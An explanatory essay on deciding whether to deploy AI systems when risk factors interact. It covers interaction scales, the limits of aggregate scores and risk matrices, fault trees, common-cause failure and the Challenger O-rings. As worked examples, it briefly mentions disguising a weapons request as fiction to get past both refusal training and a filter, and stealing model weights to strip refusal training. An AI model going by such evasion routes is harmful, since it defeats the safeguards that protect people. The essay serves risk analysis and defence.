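# Deciding whether to deploy an AI system when its risk factors interact

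## What is being decided, and what does it mean for risk factors to interact?

A go/no-go decision is the choice to deploy an AI system, deploy it under conditions, or wait. The developer that built the system usually makes this decision. Sometimes an operator does, such as a taxi firm that runs driverless cars, and in some industries a regulator must also agree. Whoever decides must judge whether the harm the system might do is acceptable before there is much evidence from real use. This is harder when the harm depends on several factors at once, because each factor can look tolerable by itself even when the combination is not.

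### The decision and its options

The decision always concerns a particular system, use and scale. A company can offer one language model as a chat service with filters, connect it to a client's databases, or publish its parameters, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can copy and alter them. Approving the chat service does not mean approving the publication of the parameters. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out how developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models should handle large-scale risks, and its glossary allows for many versions of one model, with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. The Code is voluntary, but the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* explains that developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

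*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) argues that decision-makers must consider unintended uses and foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use. It also finds the methods for anticipating misuse immature, since what a model can do depends on how people prompt it and which tools they attach to it. A claim that a model is safe therefore means little unless it specifies for whom and with which tools attached.

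Deployment under conditions can mean admitting only vetted users, widening access as monitoring results come in, or withholding the parameters at first, all of which the Code of Practice gives as examples. A staged release increases exposure in steps, each of which depends on the results of the previous one.

Developers who have signed the Code proceed only if they have determined that the risks are acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, or will foreseeably stop being so soon, the developer must keep the model off the market, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary. It must then add safeguards and repeat the assessment. A decision to deploy can therefore be reversed. Developers often use their newest systems inside the company before any public launch, so they face the same question earlier. Ziosi and colleagues note that outsiders know far less about how companies make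 that internal decision.

### What "risk" means here

The standard definition comes from two engineering consultants who worked on nuclear safety. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, define a risk analysis as the answer to three questions:

1. What can happen?
2. How likely is it?
3. If it does happen, what are the consequences?

Each answer to the first question is a scenario *s*, with a probability *p* and an amount of damage *x*. The risk is the whole set of these triplets, R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}.

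Kaplan and Garrick object to the common definition of risk as probability times consequence. Under that definition, a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths is the same risk as one certain death, but hardly anyone would treat them as the same. They prefer a curve that shows the probability of damage at least as bad as each level of severity. To draw it, the analyst sorts the scenarios by severity and adds up their probabilities, starting from the worst. The curves for two systems can cross, in which case neither system is simply riskier than the other. When the probabilities themselves are uncertain, as they nearly always are for AI, Kaplan and Garrick use a family of curves instead of one.

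They also separate risk from hazard, which is only a source of danger. The ocean is a hazard, and the risk of crossing it is much greater in a rowboat than in a liner. The distinction matters for AI because much of the published evidence is about hazards. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, point out that most public attempts to estimate risk measure what a model can do, and that capabilities are sources of risk rather than risks themselves. Even if a test shows that a model can write working attack code, the chance of harm still depends on who can use the model, against which targets, and what would stop them.

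A *risk factor* is a property of the system, its safeguards, its users or its setting that changes the chance or size of harm. The nearest term in the Code of Practice is "systemic risk source", a factor that might give rise to risk "alone or in combination with other factors". The Code's examples include skill at cyberattacks, a tendency to deceive, access to tools, the level of human oversight and the number of users. A *failure mode* is a specific way in which a system can fail or cause harm. For example, a chatbot might refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in a language that was rare in its training data. The risk factor here is the poor coverage of that language, and the failure is the answered request.

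*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. Anyone who approves a system accepts this risk, as the University of York's *Risk acceptance* points out in guidance on robots and autonomous systems. An *acceptance criterion* is a condition, fixed in advance, that the residual risk or the evidence about it must meet. The Code's main acceptance criterion is a set of measurable capability tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. Developers apply these tiers with a safety margin, a gap between the estimated risk and the acceptance limit that allows for error and anything unforeseen.

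Kaplan and Garrick would have had reservations about any fixed threshold. They held that a risk can be acceptable only as part of an option, considered with that option's costs and benefits. A small risk is unacceptable if another option brings the same benefit with less risk, and a much larger one may be acceptable if the benefit is great enough. They apply the same test to inaction, so waiting needs a risk analysis too. This is a good argument against basing the whole decision on a threshold. But a threshold set before the results come in is harder to adjust to get the answer somebody wants, and it can rule out the worst options before anyone compares the rest.

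### Interaction, with numbers

Two risk factors interact when the effect of one on harm depends on the level of the other. For example, one factor might be a dangerous capability, such as skill at breaking into computer systems, and the other might be wide access, meaning that anyone can sign up.

| Yearly chance of serious harm (invented figures) | Limited access | Wide access |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous capability | 0.1% | 0.3% |
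| Dangerous capability | 0.2% | 5% |

Opening up access adds 0.2 percentage points of risk if the model lacks the dangerous capability, and 4.8 points if the model has it. The gap between those two effects is the interaction contrast. With p₁₁ for the risk when both factors are present, p₁₀ and p₀₁ for the risk with only one of them, and p₀₀ for the risk with neither:

p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀ = 5 − 0.2 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 4.6 percentage points

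A developer who has studied the two factors only one at a time knows three of the four cells and has to guess the last. The developer might naturally add the effects, starting from 0.1% and adding 0.1 percentage points for the capability and 0.2 for wide access, to get 0.4%. Or the developer might multiply them. The capability doubles the risk and wide access triples it, so together they would raise it sixfold, to 0.6%. The true figure of 5% is more than twelve times the first guess and more than eight times the second. If the acceptance limit were 1%, either guess would lead the developer to accept a system whose true risk is well above the limit.

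Both guesses assume "no interaction", but they differ because the phrase has no meaning until someone picks a scale. No interaction means that the extra percentage points are added together on the additive scale, and that the risk ratios are multiplied on the multiplicative scale. The next table changes only the risk with both factors present.

| Risk with both factors | Interaction contrast (additive scale) | Risk divided by the multiplied prediction (multiplicative scale) |
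|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0: no interaction | 0.67: negative |
| 0.5% | +0.1 points: positive | 0.83: negative |
| 0.6% | +0.2 points: positive | 1: no interaction |
| 5% | +4.6 points: positive | 8.3: positive |

Whether two factors interact depends on whether their effects are compared on an additive or a multiplicative scale. Suppose one factor multiplies the baseline risk p₀₀ by *a* and the other multiplies it by *b*. Adding the effects predicts a combined risk of p₀₀(a + b − 1), while multiplying them predicts p₀₀ab. The difference is p₀₀(a − 1)(b − 1), which is zero only if one of the factors has no effect. So whenever both factors have an effect, they interact on at least one of the two scales. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, conclude that saying only that two factors interact is not very interesting, since it amounts to saying that both have some effect.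 A claim of "no interaction" in a safety assessment likewise needs to specify the scale.

The two scales can give opposite signs in real data, as in the lung cancer figures VanderWeele and Knol use. The risk was 1.1 in a thousand for people with neither smoking nor asbestos exposure, 6.7 with asbestos alone, 9.5 with smoking alone and 45 with both. The interaction contrast is strongly positive, at about 30 in a thousand, but the multiplicative measure is 0.78, and a value below 1 means negative interaction. If these figures reflect cause and effect, removing asbestos would prevent lung cancer in about 36 of every thousand exposed smokers but only about 6 of every thousand exposed non-smokers, so the smokers' homes should come first. Ranking by risk ratios would put the non-smokers first, because their risk falls by a larger factor, though from a much lower start.

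For a decision, then, the additive scale is the first to check, because it measures how many extra harms result. VanderWeele and Knol give a second case, in which the multiplicative scale can be falsely reassuring. Carriers of the factor V Leiden mutation have roughly seven times the usual risk of blood clots in the veins. Oral contraceptives multiply the risk by about the same factor in carriers and non-carriers, so there is almost no interaction on the multiplicative scale. But because carriers start with a higher risk, the contraceptives cause about seven times as many extra clots in them as in the same number of non-carriers. A doctor who looked only at the multiplicative scale might wrongly infer that the mutation is irrelevant to the prescription. A developer who reports that wide access "triples the risk for any model" invites the same mistake, because tripling a 0.1% risk adds 0.2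 percentage points, while tripling a 2% risk adds 4.

VanderWeele and Knol still recommend reporting interaction on both the additive and multiplicative scales, but researchers mostly report it on the multiplicative scale, probably because standard statistical software produces that measure automatically. VanderWeele and Knol cite a review of 75 epidemiological studies, of which 61% examined interaction in some form and only one gave an additive measure.

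How far this carries over to AI is partly guesswork. Nobody has a table of observed harm rates for models with and without a dangerous capability, under limited and wide access, and Ziosi and colleagues list modelling interdependencies with so little historical data among the field's unsolved problems. The AI Act, in the European Commission's *Recital 110*, describes large-scale risks as increasing with both model capabilities and model reach, which is compatible with effects that merely add up. The case for a strong interaction rests on mechanism, since a dangerous capability does little damage if nobody hostile can reach it, and neither does wide access to a harmless model. That is a good reason to expect a positive contrast, but it doesn't show how large the contrast would be.

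### Three problems that are easy to confuse

People use "combined risk" for three different situations, and the work that each one calls for is different.

In the table above, several factors combine to cause one harm. A model's skill at finding security holes and its availability to anonymous users together lead to a cyberattack that neither would have made likely alone. The decision-maker lacks a risk estimate for the combination, and cannot get one by averaging or adding separate ratings of capability and access.

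Some safeguards tend to fail together. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to refuse requests for help with weapons and also installs a filter to screen its answers. A user who disguises the request as a scene from a novel may get past both. This is a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail for the same reason. The two failures are dependent, which here means they occur together more often than independent failures would, so multiplying their rates understates the chance that both safeguards fail.

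Interaction concerns how much harm follows when events coincide, and dependence concerns how often they coincide. Either can occur without the other. If harm follows only when both safeguards fail, the two failures interact as strongly as possible, even if they coincide only by chance. Touzet and colleagues find that published work on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook dependence between events.

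The remaining problem is that one decision may have to weigh different harms. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists the four that the EU's Code names: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Suppose a new model gives no useful help with biological weapons but is unusually good at talking people into things. The decision is difficult even if nothing combines or fails together, because perfect estimates of both risks would not settle how much manipulation to tolerate in a model that is otherwise safe.

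Kaplan and Garrick give each kind of damage its own axis, which turns the risk curve into a surface. This keeps the information intact and leaves the decision-maker to weigh the different kinds of damage. Ziosi and colleagues describe one traditional way to do this, which is to accept a risk if reductions in other risks are at least as large. They doubt that such methods transfer easily to harms as different as economic loss, physical injury and rights violations, and they consider it unsettled whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. Developers' own safety frameworks mostly judge each risk separately and leave the overall judgement implicit. The Code of Practice requires both each risk and the overall risk to be acceptable, but it leaves developers to describe and justify how they judge the overall risk.

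## When does a single risk score lead to the wrong decision?

A developer can judge a system's overall risk by rating each risk factor, combining the weighted ratings into an *aggregate score* and comparing that score with a limit. This method is quick, treats every system alike and uses arithmetic that anyone can check. But a system can score within the limit even when its risk factors are dangerous together, and for some patterns of danger no choice of weights will prevent this.

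### How scores are built

The simplest score is a weighted sum, such as the one in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which federal departments must complete when they automate administrative decisions. Its 65 risk questions carry up to 169 points, including 55 for data, 52 for impact and 8 for the type of decision. Another 41 questions cover mitigation and carry up to 77 points. A project that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points has its risk score reduced by 15%. The final score puts the project in one of four levels, which determine the safeguards the department must adopt but not whether the system goes ahead.

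The arithmetic has some odd results. A project that received all 52 impact points and no others would score 31% and land in Level II, "moderate impact". A project with 88 risk points belongs in Level III, but would drop to Level II if it earned a 62nd mitigation point. Departments that don't know the answer to a question must choose the lowest-scoring option, so not knowing about a risk makes the project look safer.

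An average is a weighted sum whose weights add up to one, and choosing those weights is a matter of judgement. *CORTEX* (2025), a composite score for AI systems in operation, gives residual risk a default weight of 0.15 in a profile for public-facing systems that are not safety-critical.

Other scores are products of several factors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that scores each hazard from 1 to 64 by multiplying its frequency, its duration plus speed of onset, and its detectability plus predictability. The review gives the developer no marks for defining its method, because the framework doesn't explain how to arrive at the component ratings or how the harm would come about.

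A *risk matrix* is a grid with likelihood along one side, severity along the other, and a colour or risk level in every cell.

Comparing a weighted sum of risk ratings with a cut-off is a *compensatory rule*, meaning that a good rating on one factor can make up for a bad rating on another. The weights set how much improvement in one factor offsets a given worsening in another. The rule assumes that this amount stays the same whatever the other factors are, which is often untrue when factors interact.

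Krisper's more basic objection, in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), is that adding or multiplying most ratings has no defined meaning because they are only ranks. "High" may be 3 and "low" 1, but the numbers show only their order. The objection applies to ratings like "moderate impact" that have no quantity behind them. It is too sweeping for scales where each step stands for the same multiple, such as ten times as often, because adding those ranks amounts to multiplying the quantities behind them.

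### What a score of 0.18 leaves out

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of deciding on deployment by risk score. An organisation has set a risk threshold of 0.25 for a new AI system that analyses processes. Testing and field data put the system's risk score at 0.18, so the organisation considers it acceptable for deployment.

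The example is only meant to illustrate a type of reasoning, but it shows what a score leaves out. If 0.18 is the probability of a serious accident, it is alarmingly high. If it is an index without units, we can't tell how much safety the 0.07 gap between the score and the limit provides. And if the estimate could be off by 0.1, the true value may be above the limit.

A single score also doesn't show which factors produced it. Suppose the score is the average of eight factors, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A system with 0.18 on every factor scores 0.18. So does a system with 0.72 on two factors, say skill at hacking and unsupervised internet access, and 0 on the other six. If the assessor adds eight more factors on which the second system gets 0, its score falls to 0.09, although the system hasn't changed.

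*AURA* (2025), a scoring method for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), includes an optional coefficient that shows whether the risk is spread out or concentrated. This coefficient would tell the two systems apart, but it wouldn't show whether the two high factors make each other worse.

There is evidence that average test scores hide weaknesses in real models. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, tested 18 AI models on 1,188 items from 19 public safety benchmarks. They reworded each item in several ways and placed it in a simulated work setting. They scored the models both on the average of all responses and on the worst response to each item. The worst-case scores were 14 to 37 points lower, on a scale where 100 is safest. Even the worst-case score is an average over items, so one disastrous answer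 has little effect on it. Of 21 people who tried the public dashboard, 20 said they understood what the score represents, but only 10 said they understood what it does not represent.

The 0.18 example omits the extra steps that Lee and colleagues ask for when a decision involves several thresholds. They say the developer should fix the combining formula in advance, analyse how the inputs correlate, carry the uncertainty through to the result and examine the worst case.

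### A pattern that no weights can capture

Better weights would cure some of these faults, but there is one they cannot cure. Take four factors, each either present or absent:

- **A:** the system is good at breaking into computers.
- **B:** it can act on the internet without supervision.
- **C:** it gives wrong medical advice in a confident tone.
- **D:** patients use it with no clinician checking the answers.

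A system that can hack is dangerous if it has unsupervised internet access, because it can carry out attacks. A system that makes medical errors is dangerous if no clinician checks what it tells patients, because patients may act on bad advice. A system that can hack and makes medical errors is tolerable as long as it has no unsupervised internet access and clinicians check what it tells patients. A system with unsupervised internet access that advises patients without clinician checks is tolerable if it can't hack and its medical advice is accurate.

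Now give the factors any weights *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and block the system when its total reaches a cut-off *t*. To get all four pairs right, the weights must satisfy:

a + b ≥ t and c + d ≥ t (dangerous pairs)

a + c < t and b + d < t (safe pairs)

Adding the two conditions for the dangerous pairs gives a + b + c + d ≥ 2t. Adding the two for the safe pairs gives a + b + c + d < 2t. The same sum cannot satisfy both inequalities, so the score gets at least one of the four pairs wrong for any cut-off and any weights, including negative ones.

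Multiplying positive ratings instead of adding them leads to the same contradiction. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so a cut-off on the product is equivalent to a cut-off on that sum.

The same problem affects at least one formula meant to handle interaction. *The Last Vote* (2025), a framework for governing language models, recommends a weighted sum for independent factors and a "multiplicative" score for factors that reinforce each other. For two factors *x* and *y* of equal weight, the multiplicative score is 1 − √(1 − x) × √(1 − y). Taking logarithms turns a cut-off on this score into a cut-off on a sum. The formula also suits factors that do less harm together than their separate effects would suggest, which is the opposite of reinforcement. A rating of 0.75 on one factor and 0 on the other gives a score of 0.5, so the two separate effects add up to 1, but a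 rating of 0.75 on both gives only 0.75.

A sum can still work when factors interact. In the earlier two-by-two table, where a dangerous capability and wide access were much worse together, one point for each factor and a cut-off of two would block only the combination. *The Bipartite Swapping Trick on Graph Homomorphisms* (2011), a mathematics paper, gives the exact condition and a more general form of the proof above. For pairs, a sum with one cut-off works if and only if the factors can be ranked so that whatever is dangerous alongside a lower-ranked factor is also dangerous alongside every higher-ranked one. No such ranking exists in the example, because B is dangerous with A but not with D, and C is dangerous with D but not with A, so neither A nor D can rank above the other.

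The condition is plausible when all the factors lead to the same harm by the same route. It is much less plausible when the total covers cyberattacks, medical errors and manipulation, as an overall score for a general-purpose model would have to. How often real systems break the condition is an open question.

One of two mathematical fixes is to keep the single score but use several cut-offs, with the verdict switching at each one. *A note on the threshold numbers of cycles* (2024) reports Jamison and Sprague's result that, with enough cut-offs, this method can reproduce any pattern of safe and dangerous pairs. For example, if A scores 0, B scores 2, and C and D score 1 each, both dangerous pairs total 2 and the safe pairs total 1 and 3. But the rule must then block a system that scores 2 and pass one that scores 3, which makes no sense if a higher score means more risk.

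The better solution is to use several sums, each with its own cut-off, and require the system to stay below every cut-off. *The Lexicographic Method for the Threshold Cover Problem* (2019) traces this approach to Chvátal and Hammer, who first studied such patterns in 1977. Here two sums are enough, one counting A and B and the other counting C and D. This approach no longer gives a single score, and somebody has to know which pairs of risk factors to look for.

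### Risk matrices

A risk matrix has only two inputs, so the four-factor problem does not arise in a single matrix, but it has other problems. The standard critique, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008), shows that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. The other pairs often fall in the same band even when one risk is far larger than the other.

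A matrix can also rank hazards in the wrong order. Krisper retells an example from Cox about two fuel leaks, one that spills an ounce five times an hour and another that spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the highest frequency rating. The first leak is rated a medium risk because an ounce counts as negligible in severity, while the second is rated high. Yet the first leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

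Cox's most serious criticism is that a risk matrix can do worse than chance when the more severe hazards are also the rarer ones. Suppose a two-by-two matrix scores frequency and severity from 0 to 1, with "high" starting at 0.5. It rates a hazard as low risk if both scores are low, and as medium risk if only one is high. Suppose also that frequency always equals 0.75 minus severity. A hazard with severity 0.4 then has frequency 0.35, so the matrix rates it low, and the product of the two scores is 0.14. A hazard with severity 0.7 has frequency 0.05 and is rated medium, but its product is only 0.035. Every medium hazard in this example has a smaller product than every low one, so the matrix always ranks such a pair in the wrong order, while a coin toss would be right half the time.

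In practice, severe hazards tend to be rarer, partly because people work hardest to prevent them. In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) tested whether risk matrices can mislead, using 12 infections that blood transfusions can pass on. They took the frequencies, mostly for blood donors, from Canadian public health reports for 1987 to 1996, and rated severity on criteria adapted from Britain's National Health Service. Then they compared each infection's place in the matrix with its frequency multiplied by its severity.

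Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), which is the condition for Cox's problem. The matrix still put the 12 infections in the right bands relative to each other. Epstein–Barr virus, in the medium band, had a calculated risk of 90, above everything in the low band. But the low band was very coarse, covering a thousandfold range of risks, from 0.003 to 3.

Vatanpour and colleagues found a wrong ranking only after adding four artificial data points, generated from a curve fitted to the real ones. Two of these fell in the medium band with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, while TT virus, a real infection with a calculated risk of 3, was in the low band. So the error is possible with realistic numbers, but a strong negative correlation does not by itself produce it. The test is also weak, because the severity values used to calculate the "true" risk are themselves judgements.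 They advise keeping matrices as an aid to discussion but not using them to make the decision.

Some errors come from careless design of the risk matrix. Krisper sets out Cox's rules for a consistent matrix, one of which is that a small change in the inputs must not move a hazard straight from the lowest band to the highest. With evenly divided scales and three colours, only one colouring of a three-by-three grid and two of a five-by-five grid satisfy the rules. JPT's *Risk management*, an article for petroleum engineers, reports that most of the papers reviewed coloured their matrices inconsistently, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones.

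### The case for simple scores

The alternative to a score is often a meeting, and people are bad at combining information in their heads. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) gives the classic evidence. It uses five studies to compare human judges with simple sums of the same information. People chose which inputs to use and whether each one should raise or lower the prediction. The sums put the inputs on a common scale and weighted them equally. The table shows the correlation between prediction and outcome, where 1 would be perfect.

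| Prediction | Human judges | Equal weights | Weights fitted to data, then tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis in psychiatric patients | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades (judges from Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades (judges from Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Value of ellipses in a laboratory task | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

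Equal weights did better than the judges every time, and better than fitted weights in three of the four available comparisons. Dawes notes that fitted weights need about 15 to 20 observations per input before they outperform equal ones. Nobody has that many cases of rare harms from AI, which is a reason to keep the formula simple.

Dawes also describes a study in which doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a statistical combination of the doctors' own codings did. Dawes concludes that experts are good at knowing what to look for and much worse at combining what they find.

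In the ellipse task, the experimenters multiplied each ellipse's size, eccentricity and greyness in pairs and added the three products to get its value, so each input mattered only in combination with another. A plain sum of the three inputs still correlated with that value at 0.97, which might seem to answer the worry about interaction.

But a correlation measures how well a score orders cases overall, while a go/no-go decision depends on whether one case falls above or below a cut-off. In the four-factor example, suppose all 16 combinations of A, B, C and D are equally common, and only those containing both A and B, or both C and D, are dangerous. Counting the factors then gives a correlation of 0.76 with danger, higher than anything in the table except the ellipses. Yet blocking every combination with two or more factors stops four harmless pairs, and blocking only those with three or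 more lets both dangerous pairs through.

Critics who wanted to account for the consequences of wrong classifications raised a related objection. Dawes replied that most social choices are comparative. A university with a fixed number of places wants the best applicants, so a good ranking is enough. This is a fair answer for admissions, but approving an AI system is usually an absolute choice, because the best of several candidates may still be too dangerous to release.

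The argument that outsiders can check the scoring carries over better. Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, point out that teams under pressure to launch have reasons to rate risks as manageable. They propose adding up scores for 64 observable factors. For example, an assessor records whether anyone has tested for bias and how often incidents have occurred, rather than estimating how likely a biased result is. Outsiders can check these answers, but not a general impression.

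A score can also separate questions of fact from questions of value. Dawes describes how the Denver police wanted a new bullet in 1974 and civil liberties groups opposed it. The researchers Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers which effects mattered and asked ballistics experts to rate the bullets on those effects. They weighted the effects equally and found a bullet that was better at stopping an attacker and less likely to injure than the standard one, and all sides accepted it.

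### When a score is good enough

A score works well for deciding which systems to examine first, as long as those with low scores still get examined. Mistakes then mostly waste time. Pilots use points-based checklists similarly, to prompt a closer look before a flight.

A score used as an acceptance criterion has to meet stricter conditions. The factors should all bear on the same harm, and it should be possible to rank them in the way described above. A developer can check this before using the score by asking experts about each pair of factors, with all other factors at their safest levels, and comparing their answers with the score. Eight factors make 28 pairs, which is manageable, but 64 factors make 2,016. Even a complete check of pairs would miss a danger that needs three factors at once.

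Each step in a rating, such as from 2 to 3, should also correspond to a known change in frequency or damage. The developer should fix the formula and the cut-off before seeing the results, and the gap between the score and the cut-off should be larger than the likely error. An organisation that wanted to rely on a score of 0.18 would have to show all this, and also find the most dangerous combination of ratings that still scores below the cut-off of 0.25.

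If that combination is unacceptable, changing the weights may only move the error to another pair. It is safer to treat the combination as a separate reason to refuse deployment and use the score for other cases.

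## How can the joint effect of several risk factors be modelled?

A developer has to find a dangerous combination of risk factors before blocking it, and estimate how likely it is before comparing it with an acceptance limit. A *joint risk model* gives the probability of harm for combinations of factors, instead of a rating for each factor alone. Engineers and statisticians build these models in several ways, which differ in how much data they need and what they leave out. People have only recently tried to apply these methods to general-purpose AI, and the estimates are still rough.

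### Fault trees and event trees

A *fault tree* starts from one harmful outcome and works backwards to the events that could cause it. Gates join the events. An AND gate requires all the events below it to happen, and an OR gate requires at least one.

Suppose the harmful outcome is that an attacker gets working attack code from a chatbot. The attacker can ask for it, in which case both the refusal training and the output filter must fail. Or the attacker can steal the model's parameters and remove the refusal training. Each safeguard can fail for a reason of its own, or because the attacker disguises the request in a way that fools both. The basic events are:

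- **r:** the refusal training fails for a reason of its own.
- **f:** the filter fails for a reason of its own.
- **d:** a disguise fools both safeguards.
- **s:** the attacker steals the parameters.
- **t:** the attacker removes the refusal training from the stolen copy.

The harm occurs if (r or d) and (f or d), or if s and t. Engineers call the smallest sets of events sufficient for harm *minimal cut sets*, and find them in three steps:

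1. Write out every combination that satisfies the gates: r+f, r+d, d+f, d+d and s+t.
2. Remove repeats within a combination, so that d+d becomes d.
3. Delete any combination that contains a smaller one. Both r+d and d+f contain d, so they go.

This leaves {d}, {r, f} and {s, t}. Since {d} contains only one event, d alone can get through both of the chat service's apparent layers of protection. The analyst has learned this without estimating any probabilities.

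An *event tree* runs the other way, from a starting event through the branches that could follow. Suppose people send the chatbot a million requests for attack code. The refusal training lets through 1 in 1,000, or 1,000 requests. The filter misses 1 in 10 of those, which leaves 100. Of these, 1 in 5 leads to a successful attack, for a total of 20.

Each branch has a conditional probability, which applies only to the cases that reach that branch. The filter might miss only 1 in 1,000 bad answers overall but 1 in 10 of those that got past the refusal training, because many of these come from disguised requests. An analyst who used the overall rate would predict 0.2 attacks instead of 20.

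Trees show clearly how events combine, but Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, consider them weaker at handling feedback, shared causes and uncertain inputs. An analyst can add a shared cause by hand, like d above, but only after thinking of it. Basic trees also treat every event as something that either happens or doesn't, which suits a stolen file better than a gradual widening of access. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, suspect that trees alone are too simple for catastrophic AI risks, which involve interacting economic, political and social factors as well as failing components. Like every other method here, trees also leave out events that nobody imagined.

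### When safeguards share a cause

Suppose the refusal training and the filter each fail once in 1,000 uses. If the failures are independent, both fail once in a million uses. Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a shared cause. That cause strikes once in 10,000 uses, and both safeguards fail every time it does. The remaining failures are independent and rarely coincide, so the chance that both fail is roughly:

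0.0001 + 0.0009² ≈ 0.0001008

Both safeguards then fail together about once in 10,000 uses, a hundred times as often as under independence. Almost all of these joint failures come from the shared cause, so ordinary improvements to the safeguards hardly reduce them. If the developer halved the independent failures of each safeguard, each one's overall failure rate would fall by 45%, but the rate at which both fail would fall by less than 1%.

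Often nobody knows what share of failures has a common cause. The separate failure rates still put limits on the answer. If the safeguards fail with probabilities *p* and *q*, then the chance that both fail lies between these bounds:

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(both fail) ≤ min(p, q)

| How the two safeguards' failures are related | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|
| They never coincide | 0 |
| They are independent | 1 in 1,000,000 |
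| A tenth share a cause | about 1 in 10,000 |
| They always coincide | 1 in 1,000 |

In the worst case, the second safeguard adds nothing. Adding a third with the same failure rate would lower the probability that all three fail to 1 in a billion if their failures were independent, but the upper bound would still be 1 in 1,000. If a system is acceptable only at the figure that assumes independence, the developer needs evidence that the safeguards fail independently.

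Even a weak correlation between two failures is enough to raise their joint risk substantially. In the third row of the table, the correlation is about 0.1, which many people would dismiss as small.

A developer can measure dependence directly by running both safeguards on the same attempts and counting how often both fail. To be 95% confident that the joint failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 attempts without a joint failure. For a rate below 1 in a million, the developer needs about three million. The attempts must also resemble those that real attackers will make. Attackers repeat and share what works, so the proportion of failures with a common cause may well grow after release.

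If two events seem related but nobody can name the shared cause, the relationship can be represented with a *copula*, a mathematical function that sets how strongly the events go together without changing how likely each one is. Touzet and colleagues include copulas among the techniques that could be adapted to AI. But someone still has to choose the strength of the link, and without data on joint failures, they have to guess within the bounds above.

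### Regression and the Challenger O-rings

When there are records of both good and bad outcomes, regression can estimate the effects of several factors together. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, the usual form is logistic regression. With two factors x₁ and x₂ and a probability of harm *p*, it is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₁x₂

Here p / (1 − p) is the odds of harm. Without the product term, each factor multiplies the odds by a fixed amount regardless of the other, so the formula assumes no interaction on that scale. If this version were fitted to the three less dangerous cells of the earlier table on hacking skill and wide access, it would underestimate the risk with both factors present about as badly as multiplying the two effects did. Adding the product term, with β₃ at about 2.2, corrects this, but estimating β₃ requires observations of systems that have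 both factors.

The classic example of regression applied to a launch decision is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after take-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings should have sealed. The temperature at launch was 31°F, just below freezing, and the coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F. The evening before the disaster, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had argued with NASA about whether cold would stop the rings from sealing.

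Much of that discussion concerned the earlier flights with O-ring damage. There were seven, at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. Damage had occurred on both cool and warm days, so temperature did not seem to explain it. The picture changes when the flights without damage go in as well:

| Joint temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| Below 65°F | 4 | 4 |
| 65°F or above | 19 | 3 |

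All 16 undamaged flights took place at 66°F or above. Looking only at damaged flights leaves out the comparison that shows whether cold makes damage more likely.

In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) used all 23 flights with usable records to relate damage to six primary O-rings on each flight to the joint temperature and the pressure at which engineers had tested the joint for leaks. Temperature had a strong effect and pressure a weak one, so they dropped pressure. The temperature-only model gives each ring about an 82% chance of damage at 31°F, compared with 14% at 60°F.

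Each joint had a second ring, so damage to the primary ring alone would not cause a disaster. Dalal and colleagues therefore multiplied the chance of that damage by the conditional chances of the later steps, as in an event tree. For the joint to fail, gas had to get past the primary ring, then damage the second ring and make it fail. They estimated that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F. Waiting until the temperature reached 60°F would have reduced it to about 2%.

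Their estimate for 31°F extends the curve 22 degrees below the coldest flight on record, so the exact figure deserves little trust. Rings on the same flight might also fail together, in which case six rings would provide less information than six independent observations. Dalal and colleagues checked this by counting each flight once, as damaged or not, and still found a strong effect of temperature. The decision did not require a precise estimate, because a risk of 5% would also have been a strong reason to wait. But 23 flights would have been far too few to estimate how temperature and pressure interact.

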